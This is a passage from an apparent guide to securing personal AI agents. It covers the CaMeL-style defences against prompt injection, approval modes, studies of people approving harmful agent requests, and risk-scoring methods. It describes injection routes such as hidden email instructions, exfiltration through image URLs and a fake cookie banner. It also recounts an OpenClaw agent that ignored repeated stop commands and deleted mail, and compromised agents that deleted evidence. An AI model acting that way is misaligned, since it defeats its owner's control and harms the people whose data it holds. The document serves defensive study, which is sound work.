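3. When the program has to make sense of untrusted text, the interpreter passes the text to a quarantined model. This model has no tools and returns only a value in a set format, here an email address.
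4. The interpreter tags each value with its source and who may read it. Anything calculated from an untrusted value is untrusted too.
5. Before each tool call, a policy checks the tags. Mail to a known address goes through. If the address came from an untrusted email and isn't a known one, the interpreter can refuse or ask the owner.

In the newsletter example, hidden text instructed an agent to forward a shop's reset link. The owner asked only for a summary, so the plan has no step that sends mail. The hidden text can't add one, so at most it can distort the summary.

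An earlier design by Willison used the same two models without the tags. In that design, an attacker who couldn't add a step could still corrupt one by making the quarantined model return the attacker's address as Bob's. CaMeL's tags and policies are meant to catch this.

The design also improves privacy. The privileged model never receives the mail, so its provider doesn't either, and a smaller quarantined model could run on the owner's computer.

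### What the separation costs

A planner that can't look at the data is less flexible. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) compared CaMeL with RANDORI, their own successor to it, on the banking tasks in AgentDojo, a common test of prompt injection. They gave each system 16 tasks three times without attacks, then ran the tasks again with attacks.

| System | Tasks completed, GPT-5.2 | Tasks completed, MiMo-v2.5 | Successful attacks, both models |
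|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, policies off | 32 of 48 (67%) | 34 of 48 (71%) | 5 of 622 |
| CaMeL, policies on | 18 of 48 (38%) | 18 of 48 (38%) | 0 of 588 |
| RANDORI | 36 of 48 (75%) | 31 of 48 (65%) | 2 of 864 |

Switching on the policies cut the number of completed tasks roughly in half. Many tasks require the agent to act on what it reads, such as paying a bill using details in a file. The policy blocks the payment because the account number comes from an untrusted source. A product could turn some of these failures into approval prompts for the owner.

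Fewer than 1% of attacks succeeded even with the policies off, so most of the protection in this test came from keeping the planner away from untrusted text. About two thirds of the attacks needed a tool that the plan would never have used. An attacker who knew about CaMeL would try to corrupt values instead, and the policies would matter more. The test had only 16 different tasks, so the percentages are rough. Some of the attacked CaMeL runs also didn't finish.

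Someone also has to write and maintain the policies. An ordinary owner would need good defaults, since even Willison, who has spent two decades in application security, says he finds such rules hard to think through.

### Work that builds on CaMeL

RANDORI recovers most of the lost tasks in two ways. It rehearses its program in an artificial copy of the environment, so it can correct errors before it acts on the real accounts. The planner can also declare in advance that it will accept a particular untrusted value, such as the amount on a bill that the owner asked it to pay. An attacker can't influence that choice, because the planner makes it before the system reads anything from outside. Without these declarations, a third model, Qwen3.7-plus, completed 30 of 48 tasks instead of 36.

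Across all three models, attacks succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs. In both, the owner had told the agent to read a file and follow its payment instructions, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Keeping the planner separate can't prevent this, because the task itself required the agent to follow the file.

Garby and colleagues also found gaps in how CaMeL tracks secrets. CaMeL tags a variable when a step that depends on a secret changes it, but not when the program skips that step. A program could use the unchanged variable to reveal whether a bank balance is above a certain amount. RANDORI runs on a language with computer-checked proofs that rule out this kind of leak.

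CaMeL checks each tool call only when the program reaches it. If a rule forbids paying without approval and the plan has no approval step, the agent may do nine steps of work and fail at the tenth. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) adds a check of the whole plan before any tool runs. If some path through the plan breaks a rule, the checker returns that path to the planner, which tries to repair the plan. The check is deliberately cautious about loops, so it may reject some safe plans.

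Agents that operate a computer through its screen are a harder case, because a planner that can't see the screen has to predict what will be on it. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the planner wrote a branch for everything it predicted might appear, such as a login page or a cookie banner. The plans averaged 41 tool calls, compared with about five in AgentDojo. On 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could do without the defence, the system succeeded on 57% within five attempts but only 28% on the first. The first-attempt figure is more relevant to an owner, who can't let an agent make five attempts at a task such as booking a flight.

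Misleading screens could still trick the agent into taking a branch already in the plan. In one attack, an advertisement imitated a cookie banner. The plan included clicking cookie banners, so the agent clicked the advertisement and landed on the attacker's site.

A version for several cooperating agents appeared in October 2026. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) notes that the planner has to know the format of each tool's output in advance, so developers must document it. This is a modest job for a fixed set of tools but would be harder for an owner who adds new skills every week.

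### Defences tested on OpenClaw

Most OpenClaw owners rely on simpler defences, which try to recognise dangerous actions. Shan and colleagues built one that checks each tool call before it runs. It lets known safe commands through, looks for disguised intent and patterns typical of attacks, and holds risky calls for a person's approval. They tested it on 47 attack scenarios.

| Model | Attacks blocked without the added layer | With it |
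|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.0% | 91.5% |
| Qwen3 Max | 68.1% | 72.3% |
| GPT 5.3 Codex | 48.9% | 65.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27.7% | 31.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.4% | 25.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 17.0% | 19.1% |

The choice of model mattered far more than the added layer. The layer's largest gain was 17 percentage points, while the gap between the best and worst models was 66. Newer models may do better. The researchers left tests with real people approving the calls for future work.

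SeClaw, a variant of OpenClaw built for security, did better in a different test. It cut the success rate of attacks on one model from 67.2% to 29.6%, according to *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026). Part of the improvement came from offering fewer functions, for example by leaving out plugins that come bundled with skills. An owner can get some of the same benefit by removing unused features. Even so, an attack success rate of almost 30% is far too high for an agent that can open the owner's main mailbox.

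Other variants focus on isolation. NemoClaw runs OpenClaw in a sandbox and restricts which internet addresses it can contact, while IronClaw puts untrusted tools in separate containers and keeps credentials outside them. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) concludes that most OpenClaw defences only partly protect against hostile instructions and data leaks, because they rely on rules of thumb.

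A stricter design takes the final decision away from the agent. *SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) keeps private data in a separate store and gives the agent a reference number and a short summary. Only a separate program can send mail or make payments, and it accepts only the exact request the policy approved. If the agent changes the recipient of an invoice after approval, the program does not send it.

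Although the system's name refers to OpenClaw, Ma and Schmid tested it on general benchmarks instead, using an older model, GPT-4o mini. In AgentDojo, attacks succeeded in 4 of 629 cases (0.64%), compared with 31.5% without a defence. The share of normal tasks completed fell from 70.1% to 60.8%. All four successful attacks used actions that the policy allowed, but on the wrong person or object. A rule such as "may send email" leaves the same gap, which an owner can mostly close by limiting the recipients, as in "may send email to these five people".

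### A permission table for a mail and calendar assistant

Suppose an owner wants help with school letters, travel bookings and family appointments. The assistant has its own mailbox, which receives forwarded mail from chosen senders, and it can use one shared family calendar. It has no browser and no payment card.

| Action | Setting | Harm removed | Convenience lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read forwarded mail | Allowed | Most strangers' emails never get to the model | It misses mail that the rule doesn't forward |
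| Read the main mailbox | Impossible | It can't use reset links or login codes to get into other accounts | It can't search old messages |
| Delete forwarded copies | Allowed | The originals stay in the main mailbox, so a wrong deletion loses nothing | The main inbox stays cluttered |
| Write a draft | Allowed | A bad draft doesn't go to anyone by itself | The owner has to read it |
| Send a message | After asking, with the recipient and full text shown | Leaks by email, and messages nobody wanted | One approval per message |
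| See the family calendar | Allowed | Private appointments stay in another calendar | It may suggest a time that clashes with one |
| Add an event without guests | Allowed | It can't send invitations, so a mistake stays within the family | Someone has to remove wrong entries |
| Move or delete an event | After asking | Missed appointments | One approval per change |
| Invite someone from outside | After asking | Private details in an invitation | One approval per invitation |
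| Save a lasting note | After asking | False notes, such as a new address for the accountant | One approval per note |
| Open links or web pages | Impossible | Leaks through web addresses, and links that confirm something when they open | It can't check opening hours |
| Buy something | Impossible | Fraudulent or mistaken purchases | The owner has to book the tickets |
| Change its own permissions or the forwarding rule | Impossible | An attacker can't use the agent to widen its access | The owner makes every change |

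The lines marked "impossible" should be enforced by the permissions on the agent's accounts, not by an instruction. The agent can't read the main mailbox because it has no login for that mailbox. The "after asking" lines depend on whether the product can ask the owner for approval. If it can't ask before each message, the owner should withhold permission to send, then copy the agent's drafts and send them by hand.

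Adding events without approval is a small breach of Meta's rule if any of the forwarded mail is untrustworthy, because the agent also has private data and is changing the calendar. A hidden instruction in the mail could add a false appointment that the whole family sees. This owner accepts that risk because such an error is easy to notice and undo. Someone who coordinates visits for an ill parent might reasonably want to approve those entries too.

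Before relying on the table, the owner should ask the agent to try each action listed as impossible, using a harmless example. If it opens a web page, for instance, it has a tool the owner overlooked.

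## Approving, recording and stopping the agent's actions

The "after asking" lines in the mail assistant's permission table protect the owner only if the owner reads each request and refuses the bad ones. Experiments suggest that people often don't. It therefore matters which actions the agent asks about, what record it leaves and how quickly the owner can stop it.

### The three approval modes in Cowork

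Claude Cowork has three approval modes, and the owner can switch between them during a session.

| Mode | What happens before an action | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Manually approve | Claude asks, and the owner allows or denies | The owner allows something harmful without reading it |
| Automatically approve | An automatic check lets safe actions run and blocks risky ones | The check mistakes a harmful action for a safe one |
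| Skip all approvals | Nothing, for most actions | Almost anything the agent has access to do |

When the automatic check blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer way to do the task or asks the owner. After repeated blocks, it goes back to asking about each step (Anthropic, *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*). Claude Code does this after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026).

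On 22 October 2026 Anthropic announced that automatic approval would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. An owner on one of these plans who has never opened the setting is probably using automatic approval. On Enterprise plans, most new tasks still start in manual mode, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans*.

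In all three modes, Claude asks before it permanently deletes a file. This prompt doesn't cover overwriting a good file with a bad one or sending an email. Anthropic also warns that computer use bypasses the permission checks on other Cowork tools, so the prompt may not help when Claude works with the mouse and keyboard.

The Chrome guide adds that, in every mode, Claude is barred from making purchases or permanently deleting emails in the browser. But Anthropic's safety advice for Cowork tells owners to approve purchases by hand, so it seems unwise to rely on that ban.

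### Choosing a mode by what the owner can undo

Automatic approval is reasonable for actions whose mistakes the owner can easily correct, such as filing a receipt. Manual approval makes more sense for sending messages, making payments, deleting permanently or giving someone access. Anthropic gives similar advice, and also recommends manual approval for sensitive accounts and for the first use of a new tool or website.

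Some actions can be reversed only for a while. The owner can restore a deleted appointment, but that doesn't help if they notice the deletion after the appointment has passed. Reading a file is easy to overlook because it leaves the file unchanged, but if a confidential document goes to an outside company in the process, the owner can't take it back.

The owner can often have the agent take a reversible action instead of an irreversible one. The agent can archive mail instead of deleting it, draft messages instead of sending them, or book a hotel room with free cancellation. Each substitution removes an approval request that the owner would otherwise have to consider carefully.

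Skipping all approvals is defensible only where the owner could accept losing everything the agent can reach, such as in a virtual machine that holds copies of files and no accounts. Scheduled tasks need similar caution because nobody watches them run. Anthropic advises against letting them send messages or make purchases.

### How often people approve harmful requests

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests. Its earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave the figure as 93%. These rates don't prove that users are careless, because if one request in 1,000 is harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%.

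In a controlled experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused the command 13.6% of the time, while the automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers refused only six commands that the check allowed, so the two together would have caught 89.6%, barely more than the check alone.

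Anthropic has an interest in promoting automatic approval, and the testers, who weren't working on their own projects, may have been less careful than someone whose own mailbox was at stake. The check also does worse on subtler cases. An earlier version missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent overstepped, usually because the check treated something the user had said as permission. Anthropic concedes that the check is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully.

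People outside the software industry did better in a simulation of everyday errands. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people supervised an agent through 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the task, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these. They blocked about 68% if we exclude an unrequested call to the airport, which is fairly harmless and which most of them allowed. But 12 of them let the agent permanently delete an old work timesheet.

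Some harmful requests look harmless on their own. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file, then asks to send the file to the auditor.

In one study, participants shown an ordinary prompt approved 55% of unsafe requests. This fell to 32.5% when the prompt included the user's original restriction and a full log, and to 24.2% when it also stated the combined consequence. The second improvement could be due to chance, since only 20 people used each design. Better decisions also took longer, with the median time rising from 16 seconds to 33.

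The wide gap between Anthropic's result and the other two is probably due in large part to how common unsafe requests were. Half of the requests in Hossain and colleagues' study were unsafe, as were seven of the 18 in Yan's, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one in a whole session. Unsafe requests are normally rare, so an owner who expects to catch 60% of them is probably too optimistic.

Knowing about the risks doesn't seem to make developers check an agent's actions more closely before approving them. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents approved actions this way more often than those who didn't.

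### Noticing a hijacked or mistaken agent

An approval prompt at least tells the owner when to check what the agent is doing. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested whether people notice problems while working on a task. Their 303 participants used compromised agents, including one that leaked private information by email and deleted the evidence. With only a disclaimer at the start, 8.6% noticed anything unusual. With a reminder beside every answer, 20% did. Even when an alert interrupted the work because the agent's output looked suspicious, only 25% noticed.

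A reviewer's confidence is a poor guide to whether they have caught an agent's mistakes. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 programmers an agent that sometimes wrote faulty code that passed the visible checks. The programmers fixed the fault in 28 of 71 cases. They missed it in the other 43, and in 34 of those they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they found the fault and 5.8 minutes on the others.

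For the owner of a personal agent, a message that the hotel is booked is much like a passed check. The message might not reveal a mistake that the owner would find by reading the dates in the booking.

### Many requests and small screens

Anthropic's testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that every question uses up some of the reviewer's attention, so a system that asks about everything can be less safe than one that asks less often.

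The timing of confirmations also matters, because an early check can stop one error from spoiling all the work that follows. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), 48 people supervised agents and repaired their mistakes. Confirmations at well-chosen points reduced task time by 13.5% compared with a single confirmation at the end, and 81% of participants preferred them.

Setting rules in advance helps less than people might expect. Another group in Yan's study chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and access to private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the overreaching requests they were asked about. They blocked about 40% of the overreach, less than the people who had set no rules. "Never" is a better choice for anything the owner is sure they don't want, because they won't have to decide on a request in a hurry.

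People probably make worse approval decisions on a phone, although the evidence is indirect. Li and colleagues excluded mobile devices from their experiment. *What You See is Not What You Get* (Zhuo, Biddle and colleagues, 2023) studied a phishing exercise sent to more than 12,000 email addresses at one organisation. Mobile users were more likely than computer users to click a link when its web address was hidden behind a button or text, but not when the address was visible. Computer users can see a hidden address by hovering over the link, while phone users have to press and hold it.

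If an approval prompt on a phone cuts off the recipient's address, the amount or the file, the owner should wait to approve it until they can see the full request on a larger screen.

### What changes when the agent asks less often

Suppose an agent makes 200 requests a week and one in 1,000 is harmful. That comes to 10,400 requests a year, of which about 10.4 are harmful. If the owner catches 60% of those, the number that get through each year is:

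10,400 × 0.001 × (1 − 0.6) ≈ 4.2

At the 13.6% that Anthropic measured, about nine would get through.

Suppose a tenth of the requests are for actions the owner couldn't undo, and these include half of the harmful requests. The owner could let the agent do everything else without asking. The catch rates in the table are invented.

| Arrangement | Questions a week | Irreversible harmful acts a year | Reversible harmful acts a year |
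|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about everything; owner catches 60% | 200 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Ask only about irreversible acts; owner still catches 60% | 20 | 2.1 | 5.2 |
| Ask only about irreversible acts; owner catches 85% | 20 | 0.8 | 5.2 |
| The same, with an automatic check that catches 80% of the other harmful acts | 20 | 0.8 | 1.0 |

Asking less often helps only if the owner reads 20 questions more carefully than 200. The second row shows no benefit without that closer reading. If there is no automatic check, asking less often also leaves more mistakes to clean up. It is still worthwhile if the extra mistakes are misplaced files and the actions it prevents are wrong payments.

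Users who receive fewer approval requests should have time to read each one more carefully. Participants in Yan's study who approved every action spent about eight seconds on each, which would come to 26 minutes a week for 200 requests. People spent 33 seconds on Hossain and colleagues' most detailed prompt, and at that rate 20 requests a week would take 11 minutes.

### Why the agent's own account isn't enough

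An agent asked what it did after something goes wrong may give a false answer. The model composes its answer from whatever is in its context, which may not include the event, as was probably the case when Grok Bot denied making its requests. If an attacker has redirected the agent, the hidden instructions may also tell it to conceal what happened.

Anthropic designed its automatic check to receive the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to get an action approved. The check doesn't receive what the tools return either, which keeps out instructions hidden in an email. When Anthropic included both kinds of text in a test, the check got worse at catching overreach.

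A log is trustworthy only if it comes from the software that carries out the agent's actions and the agent cannot edit or delete it. Hossain and colleagues designed a recorder that logs each operation, its exact details, the files or accounts involved, the observed effect and where the data came from. The last item connects the auditor's file to the raw invoices. The recorder also marks missing evidence as unknown instead of treating the action as safe.

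For a personal agent, the log should also contain:

- the time, and whether the owner, a schedule or the agent itself started the task
- who approved the action, and from which device
- blocked attempts as well as completed actions
- the source of any login code, since Instinct has taken one from its owner's mailbox

It should leave out the passwords and codes themselves, or the log becomes another place to steal them from.

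If the product doesn't provide such a log, the owner can piece together part of one from other services. A mail account's security page usually lists recent logins and connected apps. Bank alerts show payments, provided the alerts go to a phone or address that the agent can't use. The sent folder is weaker evidence if the agent is allowed to delete from it.

A log helps only if someone reads it. Anthropic advises checking the results after every run of a scheduled task and watching for files or websites the owner never mentioned.

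### The OpenClaw inbox deletion

Summer Yue, the Meta researcher whose OpenClaw deleted her emails in February 2026, had told it to suggest what it would archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to" (reproduced on Willison's blog). This had worked well on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compression, which dropped the instruction.

Yue's screenshot shows her asking the agent at 6:00 pm what it was doing. A minute later she told it not to do that, then to stop, and at 6:03 she wrote "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent carried on, and one of its commands included a note to keep looping until it had cleared everything old. She ran to the Mac mini that hosted the agent and killed all the processes.

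Afterwards the agent admitted violating her instruction and promised not to do it again, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*. The promise is unreliable because the software could drop it from the conversation, as it did the instruction.

Accounts of the damage differ. Ying and colleagues write that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes an attempt to delete emails. The screenshot includes a command to trash everything older than 15 February that wasn't on a list of mail to keep. Mail services usually hold trashed messages for a while, so Yue may have been able to recover them.

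A stop message in a chat works only if the agent reads it and obeys. Yue might have stopped the deletions by using her phone to withdraw OpenClaw's access in the mail account's settings. Read-only access would have prevented them, and the agent could still have suggested what to delete.

### What to do in an emergency

Yue could reach the computer running the agent because it was in her home. Closing a laptop can also stop an agent that runs on it, such as one steered through Dispatch.

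A cloud agent runs on the provider's servers, so closing the owner's laptop doesn't stop it. The agent loses access to the computer's folders but keeps access to a connected mailbox, according to Anthropic's *What to expect with Claude Cowork in the cloud*. To stop the task, the owner has to use the provider's app or website, which they can do from another device.

In an emergency, the owner should take these steps in order:

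1. **Stop the task.** Use the stop button, not a chat message. If a local agent doesn't respond, force its program to quit.
2. **Disconnect the host.** Take the computer off the network, or shut it down if the agent is still changing files. With a cloud agent, quit the desktop app so that it can't reach the computer.
3. **Revoke tokens and devices.** Remove the agent's access in the settings of each connected service, starting with mail. Sign out all sessions, replace API keys and remove any lost device. With Trusted Devices, also end the sessions that were already running.
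4. **Change passwords.** Start with the main mailbox, and use a device that the agent and any attacker can't control.
5. **Check mail rules and scheduled tasks.** Delete forwarding rules, recovery addresses and tasks that the owner didn't set up. Check the agent's saved memory too.

Stopping the task comes first because an agent can do a lot of damage in a few minutes. Revoking access comes before changing passwords because an agent that can still read the mailbox could use a reset link to get back into an account. The last step matters because a forwarding rule can keep sending mail to a stranger after the owner has changed every password.

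If money is leaving an account, the owner should call the bank as soon as they have tried to stop the task. If the agent could reach work systems, they should also tell their employer straight away. They should save screenshots or export the log before deleting any sessions, since the bank and the employer may ask for evidence.

Anthropic advises people to learn how to disconnect the agent or revoke its access before they turn on Dispatch. An owner can practise by giving the agent a long but harmless task, such as listing every file in a folder, then stopping it from another room. A paper copy of the steps is also useful in case the owner's phone is stolen.

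## Estimating the risk for a particular person

The same agent with the same settings can be a small risk for one owner and a large one for another. Scores for whole products may help someone choose a product, but they don't reflect the owner's household, accounts or job. *OpenClaw Agent Security Risks*, by the security company Adversa AI, gives OpenClaw's default set-up 8.58 out of 10 for attack surface, 9.25 out of 10 for the damage an attacker could do, and 1 out of 15 for built-in defences. Those scores are the same for a student with a spare laptop and no connected accounts as for an accountant with clients' files.

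Jin and colleagues name four features of a set-up that affect how serious OpenClaw's risks are: whether several people share it, whether outsiders can message it, whether it uses other people's add-ons, and whether it has access to sensitive accounts or signed-in browser sessions. An owner can check all four in a few minutes and use the results to decide which risks to examine first.

### Listing what could go wrong

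The assessor, who can be the owner, makes a table with one line for each route to harm. These lines might describe a parent whose family shares a tablet:

| What matters | Who or what could harm it | Route | Control in place | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | A child | Asks the agent for a toy | A PIN for purchases | An order the parent can probably return |
| Private messages | A partner who knows the passcode | Asks the agent to summarise the mail | None | Lost privacy, and possibly danger |
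| Shop account | A stranger | Hides instructions in an email | The agent can't send mail or open web pages | A misleading summary |
| Family photos | The agent | Clears out the wrong folder | A weekly backup | A few hours' work |

It's best to start with what the person would hate to lose, then use the map of the agent's reach to find many of the ways it could be lost. The table should include a control only if the owner has tested it. The consequences should include harm to other people, such as a friend whose messages are in the mailbox.

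Each line should describe a separate loss. If a stranger gets into the shop account and then uses the stored card, both events belong on one line so that the same money isn't counted twice.

### MATRA's four stages

*MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, May 2026) describes a more formal method that also starts from the harm and works backwards. The paper applies it to an invented OpenClaw owner, a developer who runs a small online booking service alone. The developer gives the agent orders through Telegram, and the agent reads and answers customers' support emails. It can also run commands, edit the service's code and query the live database, all without a sandbox.

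The assessor first draws a diagram of how data moves through the system and lists what needs protection. The developer's list has seven items, including the database, the agent's memory and the service's customers, whom an attacker could deceive through the agent's messages.

In the second stage, the owner rates the harm from a leak, a wrong change or a loss of service as low, moderate or high for each item. The assessor also picks the threat sources that have a motive and a way in, which here are a malicious customer, a competitor, an opportunistic outsider and an accident. This stage produces nine harmful scenarios, eight of which have a high impact.

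The third stage is an attack tree, a diagram with the harm at the top and the things an attacker has to achieve below it. To steal other customers' data, a malicious customer has to make the agent follow hidden instructions and also get the data out. Under each objective, the tree lists specific ways to achieve it. For example, an email attachment could contain the instructions, and the agent's Telegram reply could then include an image whose web address contains the data. Telegram fetches the image automatically, so the data gets out without anyone clicking.

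The fourth stage rates the likelihood of each way. It compares the attacker's skill with the skill required, then considers how likely the attempt is to get past existing controls. For accidents, the chance that the model makes the error replaces the comparison of skills. The easiest way determines the rating for an objective, since an attacker would choose it. The hardest objective determines the rating for the scenario, since the attacker has to achieve all of them:

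likelihood of the scenario = lowest rating among the objectives, where each objective takes the highest rating among its ways

The risk score is the likelihood times the impact, each rated 1 (low), 2 (moderate) or 3 (high), so it ranges from 1 to 9.

### How controls change MATRA's scores

| Harm | Source | Score by default | Controls | Score afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' data leaks | Malicious customer | 9 | Sandbox without network access | 9 |
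| Customers' data leaks | Malicious customer | 9 | The sandbox, a list of permitted email recipients, and removal of web addresses that carry data | 3 |
| Heavy queries stop the booking service | Competitor | 9 | Limits on database queries | 3 |
| The agent corrupts booking records | Accident | 6 | Read-only access to the database | 3 |

The sandbox alone doesn't lower the score for the data leak, because the agent's tools for sending email and Telegram messages run outside it. The score falls only when the developer has dealt with every way the data could get out. Even then, the likelihood of a successful injection stays high, because the agent's job includes reading customers' emails.

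In the accident, the developer asks the agent to cancel unpaid bookings more than 90 days old. The agent leaves out the condition "unpaid" and cancels the paid ones too, and the payment system tries to refund them. Read-only access would prevent this, but the agent then couldn't cancel any bookings.

The score of 6 for this accident seems too high by MATRA's own ratings. Van hamme and colleagues rate the impact of accidental database corruption as moderate, but the score is based on the highest rating from any source, which is for a deliberate attack. With the moderate rating, the score would be 4 by default and 2 with read-only access.

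The score depends only on the easiest way out, so an agent with one open way out can get the same score as an agent with four. Van hamme and colleagues therefore recommend also looking at all the ways out, and they acknowledge that the rule may underestimate risk when several moderate ones interact. The ratings are based on expert judgment, and nobody has yet checked them against what happens to real owners.

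The four threat sources leave out people in the developer's home. Anyone holding the developer's unlocked phone could ask the agent for the customer list in Telegram and read the answer on the screen. The tree for this attack has only one objective, giving the order, because the borrower doesn't need to send the data anywhere. The attack takes almost no skill, and none of the controls in the table would stop it. MATRA's rules would presumably give it a 9 whether the developer lent the phone every day or once a year, because the calculation doesn't include how often someone else has the phone.

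### General risk scoring and OWASP's scores for agents

MATRA draws on the *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Assessors using the guide combine the likelihood that an event starts with the likelihood that it then causes harm, over a stated period such as a year. The guide's scale for accidents includes frequencies, from less than once in ten years to more than 100 times a year, but its scale for attacks has only phrases such as "somewhat likely", which two assessors could easily interpret differently. NIST says that assessors assign these ratings from evidence and judgment, and that the ratings are not statistical probabilities.

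The guide is for organisations, so its threat sources include insiders, competitors, suppliers and business partners, but not family members or people who borrow a phone. An assessor could still add these last two groups, because the guide treats the number of people with physical access to a system as a condition that affects risk.

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, has a scoring system made for agents. Version 0.8 came out in March 2026, according to Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*. It starts with the severity of a technical flaw, B, on a standard scale from 0 to 10, and raises it according to what the agent can do:

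score = (B + (10 − B) × F/10 × T) × M

F is the sum of ten ratings, each 0, 0.5 or 1, for features such as autonomy, powerful tools and lasting memory. T ranges from 0.5 for a theoretical attack to 1 for one already in use. M is 1 without effective safeguards and 0.67 with strong ones.

In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker gradually changes the goal of an online assistant. The flaw scores only 2.1, but with F at 6.5 and T at 0.97, the result is 7.1. Strong safeguards would lower it to 4.7. OWASP advises owners of such systems to restrict the agent's autonomy, tools or memory first, because fixing the flaw alone would barely change the risk.

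This formula doesn't cover a lent phone, because the agent obeys the borrower without any technical flaw that B would capture, and none of the ten features concerns who gives the orders. OWASP warns that its scores only rank problems. An 8 isn't twice as bad as a 4, and averaging the scores or reading them as financial losses would be a mistake.

### The formula for expected yearly loss

To compare a lent phone with a hostile email, the owner needs a common unit, and money is the most convenient. An exposure is one occasion on which a harm could happen, such as lending a phone or giving the agent a task. For each route, the owner multiplies three numbers, then adds up the results:

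expected yearly loss = sum over all routes of (exposures per year × chance of harm per exposure × loss when harm happens)

The FAIR Institute's *Fixing NIST 800-30* splits NIST's likelihood the same way, into how often a website is attacked and the chance that an attack takes it down.

Suppose a parent lends a phone or tablet 50 times a year, the chance of misuse is 1 in 500 per loan, and misuse costs $400 on average. All three figures are assumptions. The expected loss is:

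50 × 1/500 × $400 = $40 a year

This corresponds to one misuse every ten years, which is exactly the border between "low" and "very low" on NIST's scale for accidents. NIST warns that the choice of level in borderline cases can significantly affect which risks get attention first. The formula has no such borders, but its inputs are just as uncertain.

### Three people

Person A lives alone and has one personal laptop. Person B has a phone and a tablet that B's partner and children also use. Person C has a personal laptop signed in to work mail and a code repository. All three use the same agent for mail and files. All inputs below are assumptions chosen to illustrate the method.

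| Route | Who it affects | Assumed exposures a year | Assumed chance of harm | Assumed loss | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent makes a harmful mistake | A, B and C | 500 tasks | 1 in 1,000 | $60 | $30 |
| Hidden instructions in personal mail | A, B and C | 20 messages | 1 in 1,000 | $1,500 | $30 |
| Someone borrows a device | A and C | 4 loans | 1 in 500 | $400 | $3.20 |
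| Someone borrows a device | B | 50 loans | 1 in 500 | $400 | $40 |
| Hidden instructions in work mail | C | 20 messages | 1 in 1,000 | $20,000 | $400 |
| The agent makes a harmful mistake in work code | C | 100 tasks | 1 in 2,000 | $2,000 | $100 |

The totals are $63.20 a year for A, $100 for B and $563.20 for C. All three use the same product, so the differences come entirely from who borrows the devices and what the accounts give access to. A real assessment would also need to include stolen devices, stolen tokens and faulty add-ons, which would raise all three totals.

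Much of C's $563.20 would probably fall on the employer and its clients. If C counted only personal losses and expected the employer to absorb everything else, the total would be $63.20, the same as A's. The lower total would be a misleading reason to keep the work accounts connected, because the people who would pay for a leak had no say in the decision.

### Each person after two controls

The value of a control depends on which routes the person has. The effects below are also assumptions.

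| Control | Assumed effect | Saves A | Saves B | Saves C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A separate mailbox that accepts only chosen senders | Hostile personal messages fall from 20 a year to 2 | $27 | $27 | $27 |
| The agent works only on copies of files | The loss per personal mistake falls from $60 to $20 | $20 | $20 | $20 |
| Making the agent inaccessible before lending a device | Nine in ten loans no longer expose the agent | $2.88 | $36 | $2.88 |
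| Signing out of work mail and code | Both work routes disappear | $0 | $0 | $500 |

If each person picks the two controls that save the most, A chooses the separate mailbox and the copies, which lower the total from $63.20 to $16.20. B blocks borrowers from the agent and sets up the separate mailbox, which lowers the total from $100 to $37. C signs out of work and sets up the mailbox, which lowers it from $563.20 to $36.20.

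The savings can be added together because each control affects a different route. Savings from two controls on the same route would overlap. Suppose A had both the separate mailbox and an approval prompt that stopped half of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. The route costs $30 without either control, and the mailbox alone would save $27 and the prompt alone $15. Together they would save $28.50, because the prompt would halve only the remaining $3.

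The zero for C's work routes is a best-case figure. It is correct only if no synced folder, saved password or repository key remains on the laptop, which C would have to check.

### Changing the least certain input

For A, the least certain input is probably the chance that hidden instructions succeed. For B it's the chance that a borrower misuses the agent, and for C it's the cost of a leak from work mail. The table shows the yearly total when each of these inputs is ten times lower and ten times higher. Each cell gives the total before and after the two controls.

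| Person | Ten times lower | As assumed | Ten times higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $36.20 → $13.50 | $63.20 → $16.20 | $333.20 → $43.20 |
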